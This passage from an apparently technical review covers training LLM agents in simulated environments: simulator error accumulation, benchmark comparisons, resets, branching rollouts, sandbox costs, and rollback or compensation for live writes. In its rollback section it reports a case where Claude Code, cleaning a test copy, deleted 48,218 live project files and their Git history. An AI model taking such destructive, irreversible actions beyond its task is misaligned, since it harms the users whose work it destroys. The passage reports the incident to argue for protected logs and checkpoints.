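where $M$ is the simulator, $h_t$ the history, $a_t$ the action, $d_1$ to $d_k$ the retrieved examples and $g$ the task. The state is a short text. For a web shop, it lists the products and buttons but leaves out the page's code, so the simulator has less to learn. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaWeb*, use another shortcut. Most clicks change only part of a page, so their simulator predicts a description of the change and then applies it to the current page.

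Chen and colleagues fine-tune their simulator on recorded runs to which another language model has added explanations of why each action led to its result. Simia, a method from Microsoft and two universities, skips this training. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) instead give a commercial model the tool descriptions, the rules, the output format and one example run. In one of their illustrations, an agent looks up an airline customer whose profile is missing from the example. The simulator reasons that it should fill the gap with plausible data, and returns an email address, a date of birth and a credit card. To return the same card at every later lookup, as a database would, the simulator has to find its earlier answer in the history and repeat it.

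Errors accumulate because each response becomes part of the simulator's next input. If it wrongly reports that a refund to an expired card succeeded, later steps will build on a payment that should not exist. Suppose each response has an independent 3% chance of containing an error. The chance of a run without any is then

$$0.97^{10} \approx 0.74 \quad \text{for 10 steps, and} \quad 0.97^{40} \approx 0.30 \quad \text{for 40,}$$

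and 40 rounds is the limit that Li, Inan and colleagues set for a run. In practice the chance of an error probably rises as the agent explores. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text simulators, uses the term "hallucination drift" for what happens when an agent reaches states that the simulator never saw in training and the responses stop resembling those of any real system. Exploration is meant to reach unfamiliar states, so it tends to lead the agent to where the simulator is least reliable.

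The same error can affect the reward, because in both DreamGym and Simia the model that generates the outcome also scores whether the task succeeded. If it simulates a completed refund when the refund should have failed, it will probably reward the agent too.

Chen and colleagues prove, with a version of the simulation lemma, that an agent's improvement in the simulator carries over to the real environment if it exceeds a penalty for the simulator's errors. However, with a discount factor of 0.95 and a transition error of 1%, that penalty is 15.2 on a scale with a maximum of 20. They expect the errors to be very small in practice, but their check on the simulator doesn't measure them. In that check, GPT-4o graded 100 sampled runs for consistency, diversity, informativeness and factual errors. Removing the history made runs less consistent, and removing the reasoning step produced more factual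 errors. Such a grader can detect an implausible response, but it may miss a plausible false one, such as a report that a refund succeeded when it didn't.

### Matching practice on the benchmark

The case for simulated training therefore rests on experiments. Chen and colleagues trained three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters using two reinforcement learning algorithms. They used three benchmarks: WebShop, an artificial online store with 1.18 million products; ALFWorld, which consists of household tasks; and WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks on self-hosted websites, including a shop and a forum. Some agents practised on the benchmark itself for 80,000 steps, some only in DreamGym, and some in DreamGym followed by 5,000 steps on the benchmark. The table shows their success rates, averaged over the six combinations of model and algorithm.

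| Benchmark | 80,000 benchmark steps | DreamGym only | DreamGym, then 5,000 benchmark steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WebShop | 64.2% | 62.5% | 70.2% |
| ALFWorld | 69.5% | 63.9% | 70.9% |
| WebArena-Lite | 6.4% | 11.8% | 12.2% |

On WebShop, agents trained only in DreamGym's simulation performed roughly on par with agents trained on WebShop itself. On ALFWorld, all six simulation-only agents did worse than those trained on the benchmark, by 2.1 to 8.8 percentage points, although Chen and colleagues claim that the two methods perform on par there too.

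They also claim an improvement of over 40% from adding the 5,000 benchmark steps, compared with training on the benchmark from scratch. This is a relative figure, and only the WebArena-Lite results support it. The largest relative gain elsewhere was 15%, on WebShop. In 3 of the 12 comparisons on WebShop and ALFWorld, the agent with more benchmark practice did slightly better.

The WebArena-Lite result is less impressive than it looks. The paper's text gives success rates above 30% for agents trained only in simulation, but its results table shows 9.1% to 14.5%. With one of the algorithms, the smallest model went from solving 12 tasks to solving 22. The agents that practised on the benchmark were also at a disadvantage, because the researchers could run only four sessions at once, some runs failed to execute and the benchmark misjudged some results.

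DreamGym's training "without external interaction" still depends on earlier interaction, because its simulator learned from 3,600 recorded runs on WebShop, 4,800 on WebArena and 5,200 on ALFWorld. At about ten steps per run, the researchers' rule of thumb, that is 36,000 to 52,000 steps in each environment that DreamGym replaces. A smaller set may be enough, since an agent scored above 50% on WebShop with a simulator trained on 10,000 steps.

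The origin of those recordings matters more than their number. Some came from programs that acted at random. This is harmless on a benchmark, but in a working shop it would mean issuing random refunds, which simulation is supposed to prevent. The shop could train a simulator on its clerks' records instead, but those don't show what happens after actions that clerks never take.

### Why a simulator can teach more than its original

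In some tests, agents learned more from a simulator than from the environment it imitated. Li, Inan and colleagues found this on OfficeBench, a benchmark of tasks in programs such as Word, Excel, a calendar and email. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from simulated runs. It completed 57.8% of tasks that needed two programs and 27.3% of those that needed three. Reinforcement learning on single-program tasks in OfficeBench itself raised these scores to 60.8% and 28.6%. The same training in an environment simulated by OpenAI's o4-mini raised them to 64.7% and 34.5%.

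*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* suggests that the simulator gave more consistent signals than a noisy real environment. The example from Li, Inan and colleagues points to a different cause. OfficeBench returned a short, fixed failure message, while the simulator explained that a proposed meeting overlapped with a lunch break, and the agent corrected its plan. The simulator was thus also teaching the agent, and OfficeBench might have worked just as well with better error messages. Such explanations also have to be true. A payment company may say only that it declined a refund. If the simulator always adds that the card has expired, the agent may learn to ask every customer whose refund is declined for a new card.

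Li, Inan and colleagues also trained models to imitate recorded runs, comparing simulated runs with benchmark runs. With datasets of equal size, the simulated runs were about as useful on OfficeBench and AgentBench (a mixed set of computer tasks) and more useful on τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench. Larger simulated datasets were much more useful. For example, the researchers generated 90,000 customer-service conversations from about 5,000 originals. On τ²-Bench, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 23.8% without this training, 35.7% after training on the original conversations and 49.3% after training on the simulated ones.

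This is good evidence that simulation can extend a small dataset, but weaker evidence that the simulator was accurate. GPT-5 and o4-mini wrote the agent's side of each conversation as well as the responses, so the smaller model could learn from how stronger models work even where the simulated database was wrong.

A simulator can also be used to select the tasks an agent practises. DreamGym finds tasks that the agent only sometimes completes and generates harder variations of them. Group-based training needs such mixed results. If the agent succeeds in a share $p$ of its runs, the variance of its reward is $p(1-p)$, which is largest when $p$ is one half. Without the task generator, success fell from 63.9% to 57.3% on WebShop and from 13.3% to 7.3% on WebArena-Lite. The 7.3% is no better than the corresponding agent achieved by practising on the benchmark itself, so task selection may account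 for much of DreamGym's advantage on WebArena-Lite.

*LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes UI-Simulator, which generates web pages and phone screens. GPT-4o-mini predicts the general content of the next page, drafts its details in prose and converts the draft into a structured page. Ordinary code handles predictable actions such as scrolling. GPT-4o-mini then explores the generated pages as a "teacher" and afterwards writes an instruction that matches what it did. Smaller models learn by imitating these runs.

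Training on simulated runs raised one small model's success rate on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks, from 2.34% to 6.28%. On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks, another model rose from 0 to 8.6%. When Wang and colleagues collected a similar number of runs on the benchmarks themselves, the same method reached only 4.31% and 4.7%. They explain that many searches on the benchmark sites found nothing, some pages required a login, and the few accounts offered little variety. The simulated pages did not have these restrictions.

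In both results, the agent still fails more than nine tasks in ten. The empty search results that spoiled the training runs also occur in real work. A refund agent trained only on successful order searches has had no practice with a customer who mistypes her order number.

### What these experiments call real

In all three papers, the "real environment" is a benchmark. WebShop and OfficeBench are programs written for research, WebArena consists of self-hosted sites, and in τ²-Bench GPT-4.1 plays the customer. The experiments therefore compare one isolated environment with another. They show that a language model can often replace a coded benchmark for training, which is useful because benchmarks are expensive to build and slow to run. But they don't measure how either environment differs from a working business. For example, if no customers in the benchmark dispute charges, an agent trained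 in the simulation could perform as well as one trained on the benchmark without having learned to handle disputes.

Ding and colleagues come closer to such a measurement. They trained agents on simulated web pages and tested them on WebArena and WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. They report consistent and significant improvements on both. The improvements can't all be attributed to the simulator, because the training also included expert runs recorded on actual web pages. *WebHarbor* points out that benchmarks on live websites rarely include tasks that require a login, and most refunds, purchases and account changes require one. A good score on WebVoyager is therefore evidence that searching and navigating can transfer to live sites, but it is probably much weaker evidence about writes.

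There is no standard test yet for measuring the fidelity of a synthetic environment. Li and colleagues note in their survey that methods for checking whether such an environment is correct are well established, but measuring its fidelity remains under-researched.

### When an agent leaves its simulator

In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when an agent playing the Atari game Breakout moves from simulation to physical equipment. They trained one agent in each of three systems. In the simulator, the agent received the exact game image, and the game waited for each move. In the second system, the agent watched the screen through a camera, but the game still waited. In the full physical system, the game ran on a separate computer without pausing, and the agent played through a camera and a device that imitated a keyboard.

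Each agent trained for 10 million steps, which took 0.3 days in the simulator, 8.2 with the camera and 19.1 on the full system. Zhou and colleagues then converted the game scores to a human scale:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

Random play scores 0 and an average human player scores 1. The table shows the mean of the middle half of 100 test games.

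| Where the agent trained | Tested in the simulator | Tested with the camera | Tested on the full system |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simulator | 11.6 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Camera system | Not reported | 0.65 | Not reported |
| Full physical system | Not reported | Not reported | 0.49 |

The scores of 11.6, 0.65 and 0.49 belong to three different agents, each tested where it had trained. They show how much harder Breakout is to learn through a camera and a keyboard in the same number of steps, not how much performance is lost in moving from simulation to reality. That loss is the fall from 11.6 to 0.01 or 0.02 for the agent trained in the simulator. On the full system, that agent played hardly better than at random, while the agent trained there scored more than 20 times as much.

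Training on physical equipment didn't produce a robust agent either. When Zhou and colleagues shifted the cropped camera image by five pixels, the scores of 0.65 and 0.49 both fell to 0.02. The agents had apparently learned to play only under one narrow set of conditions.

Results from a small network that learned one game from pixels are poor evidence of how much a language-model agent's performance would drop. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the layout of WebArena's pages, the success rate of the agent trained in UI-Simulator dropped only from 6.28% to 5.54%. The difference in timing is more relevant to the refund agent, because a simulated shop can be paused while the agent thinks, but in a real shop the customer may give up or a clerk may change the order.

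### Varying the simulator, adding failures and using real data

Robotics researchers often change a simulator's details at random during training so that the agent can't depend on any one version. Liu and colleagues recommend this technique, domain randomisation, for language-model agents too. The results on shuffled pages provide some indirect support. UI-Simulator's agent lost 0.74 percentage points on WebArena, while an agent from OS-Genesis, a method that collects its training runs in the test environment, lost 1.73. But the two methods also used different teacher models, and on AndroidWorld neither agent's score changed much.

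Wang and colleagues have stronger evidence about the variety of the training runs. Their system suggests a new goal to the teacher whenever it finishes the previous one. Without these suggestions, the teacher kept choosing the same one or two items on a page, and a statistical measure of task diversity fell from 153 to 118. Removing them also reduced success from 6.40% to 1.72% on WebArena and from 12.9% to 5.2% on AndroidWorld, in the version of UI-Simulator that also uses some benchmark data. Generating each page in one step made the pages more generic and lowered the scores to 4.06% and 9.1%. Variety seems to matter a great deal, though the suggestions may also have made the runs more coherent.

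Training in varied simulations doesn't teach an agent which one matches the real world. If the share of store credits that lead to a dispute ranges from 0% to 50% across simulated shops, the agent might learn to adjust as real disputes come in, but it won't know the real shop's rate on the first day.

An agent learns nothing about timeouts from a simulator that always responds promptly. Liu and colleagues propose simulating failures by varying how often calls time out, cutting some responses short and making a first call fail so that the agent has to recover. For refunds, the simulator would need two kinds of timeout, one before the payment company has sent the money and one after. An agent that has encountered both has a reason to check the payment record before retrying, because a second attempt could pay the customer twice.

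This proposal is sensible, but Liu and colleagues don't test it. AgentRobustBench found that faults of this kind reduce accuracy, so practice might be worthwhile, but it didn't show that practice in a simulator would help.

Adding a little real data after simulated training has the best experimental support, though the real data in these experiments comes from benchmarks. In DreamGym, adding 5,000 benchmark steps raised average success by 7.7 points on WebShop and 7.0 on ALFWorld, but by 0.4 on WebArena-Lite. Chen and colleagues don't report results for an agent trained on those 5,000 steps alone, so it is unclear how much the simulated training contributed.

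Wang and colleagues make that kind of comparison. They let UI-Simulator look up recorded steps from the benchmark while it generates pages, which raised success from 8.6% to 12.9% on AndroidWorld and from 6.28% to 6.40% on WebArena. OS-Genesis, with the same amount of benchmark experience, reached only 5.2% and 1.48%. Simulation can apparently help agents learn more from a small set of real examples, at least on phone tasks.

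The shop could supply examples for this kind of lookup from its clerks' records. DreamGym's second stage would be harder to copy, because reinforcement learning depends on the results of the agent's own actions. At ten steps per run, 5,000 steps are about 500 refund requests. Researchers can reset a benchmark environment after a bad decision, but in the shop, an agent that is still learning would be making those decisions with real customers' money.

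## What isolated copies add: resets, retries and parallel trials

A simulated shop can return to the moment before the agent made an offer, as often as training requires, so the agent can try a different offer on the same simulated customer. A real customer would remember the first offer. Dozens of copies of the shop can also run at once. Isolation hides some consequences from the agent, but it also allows experiments that are impossible on the main store, and some of these make learning much faster.

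### Three kinds of access

*Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2023) compares three kinds of access to an environment. With ordinary online access, the agent starts every run at the beginning and can only move forward. Local access, which is the local simulator described earlier, also lets the agent return to states it has already seen. Random access, which is the generative model described earlier, lets it query any state.

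An agent working on real orders has only online access, while an agent that can restore a branch or simulation has local access. Random access is hard to provide because the agent would have to know which states are possible. An engineer could write any record into a test database, but an invented order might have a refund without a charge, and the agent would gain little from practising on it. Local access avoids this problem because the agent returns only to states it has already seen, which must be possible.

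The agent can reset, retry and run parallel trials only during training. Once it serves real customers, it has to choose one action and can't go back and try another, so the aim is a policy that works without resets.

### Returning to states that are hard to reach

Resets help most when a reward lies at the end of a long sequence of correct actions. Yin and colleagues use a test called Deep Sea, a grid in which the agent moves down and either left or right at each step. The agent earns the main reward only if it goes right every time. On a grid of 50 rows, random moves succeed with probability $2^{-50}$, or about once in a quadrillion runs.

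Their method stores the states the agent visits. It starts some runs at the beginning and the others at the stored state whose value the agent is least certain about. Without resets, only one of four agents earned clearly more than zero in Deep Sea within 300,000 simulator queries, and all four did significantly better with them.

The same method worked on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that gives points only after a long series of specific actions. An average human scores 4,753. A fairly simple agent trained with resets scored as high as 14,300 while collecting data, but the policy it learned scored about 7,100. The difference suggests that, with resets, finding a good route was easier than learning to follow it reliably.

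An earlier algorithm, Go-Explore, handles these tasks separately. It first returns to promising states and explores from them until it finds a good route, then trains a policy to follow that route robustly. According to Yin and colleagues, it matched or beat the best results on 11 Atari games, and its score of about 43,000 on Montezuma's Revenge was still the record in 2023. They add that its rules for choosing states were tailored to those games.

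Resets made less difference elsewhere. They improved learning on the game PrivateEye but had no clear effect on Venture, where rewards are more frequent. On Pitfall, the agent failed to score with or without them, perhaps because the screen doesn't show everything the agent needs to know. In the standard version of a pole-balancing task, two of the three agents learned about equally fast with or without resets. A refund agent would probably gain little from resets if its cases end after three steps with a clear score, but it could gain much more if it has to handle a dispute after a dozen steps.

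Always starting from a stored state also causes trouble. On Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that never started at the beginning of the game performed badly, and Yin and colleagues suspect it forgot how to play the opening. Starting anywhere from 10% to 30% of runs at the beginning worked about equally well.

### What resets can and cannot guarantee

*The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) proves that local access can make learning feasible in environments with too many states to list. The proof assumes that one of the learner's candidate value functions gives the correct expected return for every state and action under the best policy. It also assumes that the environment has low "coverability", meaning that a single distribution of situations gives reasonable weight to everything any policy might reach. Coverability can still be low when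 customers word their messages in endless ways, if those messages come from a few dozen kinds of case.

For tasks of $H$ steps, with coverability $C$, a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of candidates and an allowed loss of $\varepsilon$, the number of samples grows at most in proportion to

$$\frac{H^5\, C^2 \log(|\mathcal{Q}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^4}$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. Doubling the number of steps multiplies this bound by 32. By comparison, a requirement that grew like $4^H$, as in the worst case for learning from fixed records, would be squared.

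Resets let a learner distinguish wrong predictions from bad luck. Suppose a refund in the simulated shop succeeds half the time, and that success is worth 1 and failure 0. The correct prediction is 0.5, yet it misses every outcome by 0.5, a squared error of 0.25. For a refund that always succeeds, a prediction of 0.5 is wrong, but its squared error is also 0.25. A learner that sees each state only once can't tell the two cases apart. If it restores the state and repeats the refund 100 times, it can compare the prediction with the average outcome. The expected squared error is then $0.25/100 = 0.0025$ for the correct prediction and still 0.25 for the wrong one.

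The algorithm behind this guarantee is impractical because it has to search the whole set of candidate functions for the most optimistic one that fits the data. Mhammedi and colleagues also give a more efficient algorithm, but it needs stronger assumptions. One version requires the best action in every state to be better than the next best by a fixed margin. They prove that resets are enough in these environments but only conjecture that online access is insufficient under the original assumptions, so the paper leaves open whether resets are necessary.

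A learner that only searches a set of policies can need an impractical number of trials even with resets. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that this number can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the learner can query any state and coverability is only 2. Their example resembles the combination lock described earlier, except that each position looks different on almost every visit. The learner can't recognise where it is or tell whether it has already made a mistake, so it learns almost nothing from a partial success.

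The same paper also studies a learner that can start from a wide spread of states chosen in advance. This isn't enough on its own when the set of policies may not include the best one. Also letting the learner return to states it has already seen solves the problem, at least in environments where a small number of hidden states generate all the observations and the starting states cover them well enough. For the refund agent, this is a reason to start practice runs from a varied sample of half-finished cases, in addition to letting the agent restore its own.

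### Two actions from one restored state

Resets can also show which action affected the outcome. For example, the refund agent could handle the cracked water bottle twice in a simulated shop, then go back to the second run and change one decision to see whether the result changes.

| Run | Before the decision | Decision | Final score |
|---|---|---|---:|
| First | Finds the order at once | Refund | 0.9 |
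| Second | Opens the wrong order and annoys the customer | Ask for a photograph | 0.5 |
| Second, restored | The same mistake and the same annoyed customer | Refund | 0.4 |

The refund scores 0.4 higher in the first two runs, but that difference includes the effect of opening the wrong order. The last two runs are identical up to the decision, and there asking for a photograph scores 0.1 higher. Under the group formula used earlier, these two scores have a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so the photograph receives +1 and the refund −1. Both runs share the earlier steps, so the +1 and −1 cancel out for those steps.

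One pair of runs can still mislead, because the simulated customer may happen to be more patient in one of them. Suppose differences between cases before the decision give scores a standard deviation of 0.3, and independent luck afterwards adds 0.1. The variance of the difference between two separate runs is $2(0.3^2 + 0.1^2) = 0.2$. For two runs from the same state it is $2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.02$. To measure the effect with a standard error of 0.05, the agent needs

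$$\frac{0.2}{0.05^2} = 80 \text{ pairs of separate runs, or } \frac{0.02}{0.05^2} = 8 \text{ pairs from restored states.}$$

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced a training method with a variant, called vine, that compares several actions from the same state. The agent first completes several ordinary runs. The method then selects some of the states reached in those runs, tries several actions from each, and follows every action with a short run. The short runs from a given state use the same sequence of random numbers, which removes part of the difference in results that is due to luck. Reusing random numbers is easy in a physics simulator but harder when a language model plays a customer, because conversations that follow different actions contain different words from the first reply onward.

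Vine's estimates of each action's value are more accurate than those from the same number of estimates in ordinary runs, but each one takes far more simulator calls. Schulman and colleagues compared the two methods on seven Atari games. Vine scored higher on two (7,732.5 against 1,973.5 on Q\*bert, for example), tied on one and scored lower on four. The researchers ran each method only once per game and warn that results vary substantially between runs, so the comparison doesn't settle which is better. Both methods succeeded on simulated walking and swimming tasks.

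### Branching runs when training language-model agents

Language-model training has since adopted the same idea. *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025), a study of branching during reasoning, lists several versions. VinePPO continues a partly written answer several times to estimate its value, and TreeRL branches where the model is most uncertain about the next word.

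Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply branching to agents that use tools. Their method, Tree-GRPO, works as follows:

1. The agent completes $M$ separate runs on a task. Each becomes the trunk of a tree.
2. The method picks $N$ random steps in each tree, where a step consists of a thought, an action and the resulting observation.
3. The agent continues from each of these steps to a new ending. The method can repeat this and the previous step $L$ times.
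4. Training scores each run against the others in its tree and against all runs on the task, then adds the two scores.

A branch starts halfway through a run on average, so it costs about half as much as a full one. If a full run costs $B$, the expected cost is

$$M B + \frac{M L N B}{2}$$

The published formula omits $M$ from the second term, but the budgets in the paper's results fit the version given here. With $M = 2$, $N = 2$ and $L = 1$, the agent gets six complete runs on the budget of four.

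Ji and colleagues tested this on questions that require the agent to find facts from several sources with a search tool. The table gives the average percentage of exactly correct answers for a 3-billion-parameter model.

| Budget per question, in full runs | Separate runs | Branched runs |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 14.9 | 31.6 |
| 4 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
| 8 | 31.4 | 36.4 |
| 16 | 33.9 | 37.3 |

With a budget of two runs, the agent trained on separate runs barely learned to search in several steps. At larger budgets, branching's advantage shrank to 3 to 5 points. The last two rows show the best of several branching arrangements, but even the worst beat separate runs. Branching with a budget of 4 also beat separate runs with a budget of 16. Larger models gained less from branching at a budget of 4, with 1.4 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 3.5 for a 14-billion-parameter one.

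About 2 points of the gain at a budget of 4 probably come from having more runs, since branching raised the score from 31.8 to 33.8 even when training compared all runs on a question as one group. Adding a comparison within each tree raised the score to 36.8. Training collapsed when it used only the within-tree comparison, because the average over three runs per tree was too unstable.

The 2026 robot-training paper *Z-1* addresses which steps should receive credit when runs share a beginning. It excludes the steps that all runs share from training, because they can't cause differences in outcome. Once some runs have split off, it also trains on the steps that the others still share. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026), another tree-search method, cites recent variants for image generators and agents that work over many turns.

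Ji and colleagues could branch easily because their agents only searched. Their method returns to an earlier step by reusing the text up to that point. But a refund agent also changes orders, and a programming agent changes files. Editing the text doesn't undo those changes, as Dong and colleagues point out. The gains were measured at equal budgets, which count the model's output and tool calls but not the time needed to restore a database or a running program.

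### What parallel trials cost in machine time

That time matters because GPUs, the processors that run and train the model, are expensive and may sit idle during it. Training often starts 16 or 64 rollouts from the same state, and each one needs its own sandbox. Tree-based training also needs new sandboxes in the middle of a run.

Dong and colleagues estimate how much of each training step the GPUs spend working. If the system creates all the sandboxes, then generates the rollouts and finally updates the model, the share is

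$$U = \frac{T_{\text{gen}} + T_{\text{train}}}{T_{\text{sandbox}} + T_{\text{gen}} + T_{\text{train}}}$$

Here $T_{\text{sandbox}}$ is the time to create the sandboxes, $T_{\text{gen}}$ the time to generate the rollouts and $T_{\text{train}}$ the time to update the model. For 64 rollouts, the published results imply about 3.3 seconds of generation and 4.5 of training. Creating the sandboxes takes about 0.4 seconds on DeltaBox, which copies a process that is already running, and 8.9 on CubeSandbox, which clones whole virtual machines. This gives

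$$U_{\text{DeltaBox}} \approx \frac{7.8}{8.2} \approx 95\%, \qquad U_{\text{CubeSandbox}} \approx \frac{7.8}{16.7} \approx 47\%$$

Some training systems avoid the wait by generating rollouts and updating the model at the same time. The GPUs that train the model then stay busy, but each rollout comes from an older version of the policy. Dong and colleagues measure this staleness as

$$S = \frac{T_{\text{sandbox}} + T_{\text{gen}}}{T_{\text{train}}}$$

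which is the number of updates the trainer can complete while a batch of rollouts is being prepared. If $S$ is 2, the model has changed twice by the time it learns from the batch, so some of the mistakes in it may be ones that the current policy no longer makes. Dong and colleagues aim for a value below 1.

| System | GPU time in use, 16 and 64 rollouts | Staleness, 16 rollouts | Staleness, 64 rollouts |
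|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeltaBox | 95–97% | 1.67 | 0.81 |
| E2B | 66–67% | 2.94 | 1.58 |
| CubeSandbox | 47–57% | 3.56 | 2.71 |

Only DeltaBox meets the target, and only with 64 rollouts. With 16, the update is so short that generation alone takes longer, and even instant sandboxes wouldn't bring staleness below 1.

Dong and colleagues estimated these percentages from separately measured times rather than measuring them in a full training run. The short generation time makes sandbox creation look more important than it would be in many agent tasks. If generating the 64 rollouts took five minutes and nothing else changed, CubeSandbox would also reach 97%. But the formula counts sandbox creation only once per training step, while tree-based training may need it at every branching point. It also leaves out the time GPUs spend waiting for tools.

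If the refund agent runs 64 rollouts that change orders, each needs its own version of the order database as well as its own sandbox. The hosted Neon service in BranchBench allowed only 20 live branches at a time. Unless the shop uses a database without that limit, most of the rollouts would have to wait for a branch, however quickly their sandboxes started.

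## Rollback and compensation when writes reach real systems

A shop that can't give every rollout its own copy of the database could let the agent write to the live one and reverse its mistakes. The agent then learns how the real payment company responds, which it can't learn from a copy. But each mistake affects real customers until the shop reverses it, and some mistakes can't be reversed.

### Checkpoint, act, check, then keep or restore

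The basic cycle has four steps. The system records the current state, lets the agent act, checks the result, and either keeps the change or returns to the recorded state. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, applies this to an agent that runs shell commands:

1. A policy engine sorts the commands. Read-only commands run immediately, and the engine blocks known destructive ones, such as formatting a disk.
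2. Before any other command, such as a package installation, the sandbox copies the project directory.
3. The sandbox runs the command and reads its exit code, a number that is 0 if the program reports success.
4. If the code is 0, the sandbox deletes the copy and keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the copy.

The sandbox handled all 80 test attempts correctly, including 20 induced failures. But its check is weak, because an exit code of 0 only means that the command reported no error. If the agent deletes the wrong folder, the command succeeds and the sandbox discards the copy that could have restored it. A list of forbidden commands won't catch many such mistakes either, because everyday jobs like bug fixing and setup require commands that can't be banned. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey, cites a study that confirmed 547 safety failures of coding agents, more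 than 65% of them during bug fixing or setup.

The refund agent needs a check on the outcome, for example that exactly one order changed and that the refund did not exceed the price. The check covers only what happens before it runs. If a customer disputes a charge three weeks later, the shop will already have discarded the checkpoint.

The checkpoint must also include everything the action can change. Wang and Zheng note that Claude Code's snapshots of individual files miss changes made by shell commands, such as installing a package.

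### What the checkpoints cost

Yan puts the overhead at 14.5%, or about 1.8 seconds per command, but the timings in the same paper give a much higher percentage. Installing a package took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 with it:

$$\frac{6.51 - 4.69}{4.69} \approx 39\%$$

Most of the delay came from copying a 250 MB project. At the same speed, copying a 10 GB project would add more than a minute to every command that needs a checkpoint.

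*Planarian* avoids most of this copying by saving only the files and memory that have changed, and it does much of the work while the agent waits for the language model. The table shows how much longer tasks took with snapshots than without.

| Tasks | Planarian | Full snapshots |
|---|---:|---:|
| 9 system-administration tasks from Terminal-Bench | 1% | 20% |
| 16 build and configuration tasks from DevOps-Gym | Under 3% | 59% |
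| 50 database tasks, including reversal of the database changes | 3% | Not tested |

On a ten-minute task, 1% is six seconds and 59% is almost six minutes. These tests replayed recorded tool calls, so they measure the overhead of the snapshots and not whether an agent uses them well. A faster language model would leave less waiting time during which snapshot work can run without delaying the task.

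### What a rollback must not erase

If a rollback also restores the agent's memory, the agent faces the same situation with the same information and will probably repeat its mistake. Suppose it chooses a particular wrong action 80% of the time. If its memory is blank after every failure, it will make that mistake an average of

$$\frac{0.8}{1 - 0.8} = 4$$

times before it tries something else. If it keeps a note of the failure and heeds it, it will make the mistake at most once.

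Planarian therefore keeps the agent's context, which is the text that the model reads before each decision, including its earlier actions and their results. On its own, this text would be misleading because it might mention a file that the rollback has removed, so Planarian adds a notice that a rollback has occurred, a description of the restored state and a summary of what happened when the agent last continued from there.

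In tests on three games, an agent could use this system to return to an earlier point after it died. Within 100 steps, it scored 15 times as much as an agent without snapshots in Mario, and 1.4 times as much in Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft. Rollback doesn't account for the whole gain, because taking snapshots without allowing rollbacks also raised the scores, possibly by changing the timing of the games. No test used rollback without the notes, so it's unclear how much the notes contributed.

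Some agents don't use such information. Yan reports that small language models sometimes kept retrying a command after the sandbox refused it.

The log of external effects must also survive a rollback. If the agent emails a customer and the system then returns to a checkpoint from before the email, only the log can keep the agent from sending it again.

The log and the saved copies also need to be kept where the agent can't change or delete them. TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, based on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, reports that Claude Code was cleaning up a test copy of a project when it followed links to the original and deleted 48,218 live files. The agent also destroyed the contents and history stored in the project's Git repository, so Git could still list thousands of file names but couldn't restore the files.

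### Holding, compensating and forbidding external effects

A system can hold an external effect until the whole task commits, let it happen and compensate for it later, or forbid it. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the first two options with an agent that reserves a hotel, a flight and a car and then emails a confirmation.

Atomix lets the reservations go through immediately, so the agent receives the providers' real confirmations. If a later step fails, Atomix cancels the reservations in reverse order, though the hotel may charge a cancellation fee. An email can't be cancelled once it is sent, so Atomix holds it and returns only a "queued" status to the agent. Atomix sends the email if the booking commits and discards it if the booking fails.

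Planarian takes the third approach and rejects any request to an outside service that it can't compensate for. Its prototype can reverse only database changes, so an agent using it could correct an order record but couldn't send an email.

For the refund agent, the choice determines what it can learn.

| Approach | What happens to a refund | What the agent can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | It waits until the agent has finished the case | Nothing from the payment company until then |
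| Compensate | The money goes out, and a new charge recovers it if the refund was wrong | The payment company's real answer, and the customer's reaction up to the reversal |
| Forbid | The refund tool returns an error | That the action is not allowed |

An effect produces no feedback while the system is holding it. The payment company can't reject a refund it hasn't received, and the customer can't reply to an email that is still in a queue. The system therefore has to decide whether to commit the action without the information that would best show whether it was right. If the system later releases the refund and the card has expired, the agent may already have told the customer that the money is on its way.

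This also limits the training data. If 1,000 attempts produce held refunds and the check approves 200, the agent can learn from at most 200 real outcomes, all from the kinds of cases the check approves. If the check rejects every offer of store credit, the agent never finds out how customers react to one, just as on a branch. For the approved cases, the shop can save the run and attach the real result when it arrives. As in shadow execution, the acknowledgement itself should earn no reward.

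Compensation gives the agent more information, but its mistakes affect real customers. A customer who receives a refund by mistake sees the money arrive and then disappear. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells a tool for reversing agents' changes, warns that one-way transactions such as bank transfers are harder to undo. Reversing an action early also limits what the agent can learn. If the shop withdraws a store credit after an hour, the agent won't find out whether the customer would have spent it.

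A provisional action can sometimes avoid this choice. In the Atomix example, the agent places a refundable hold on a flight, which it can later release. Unlike a queue acknowledgement, the hold is a real response from the airline. It confirms that a seat is available, though it doesn't show whether the traveller will turn up.

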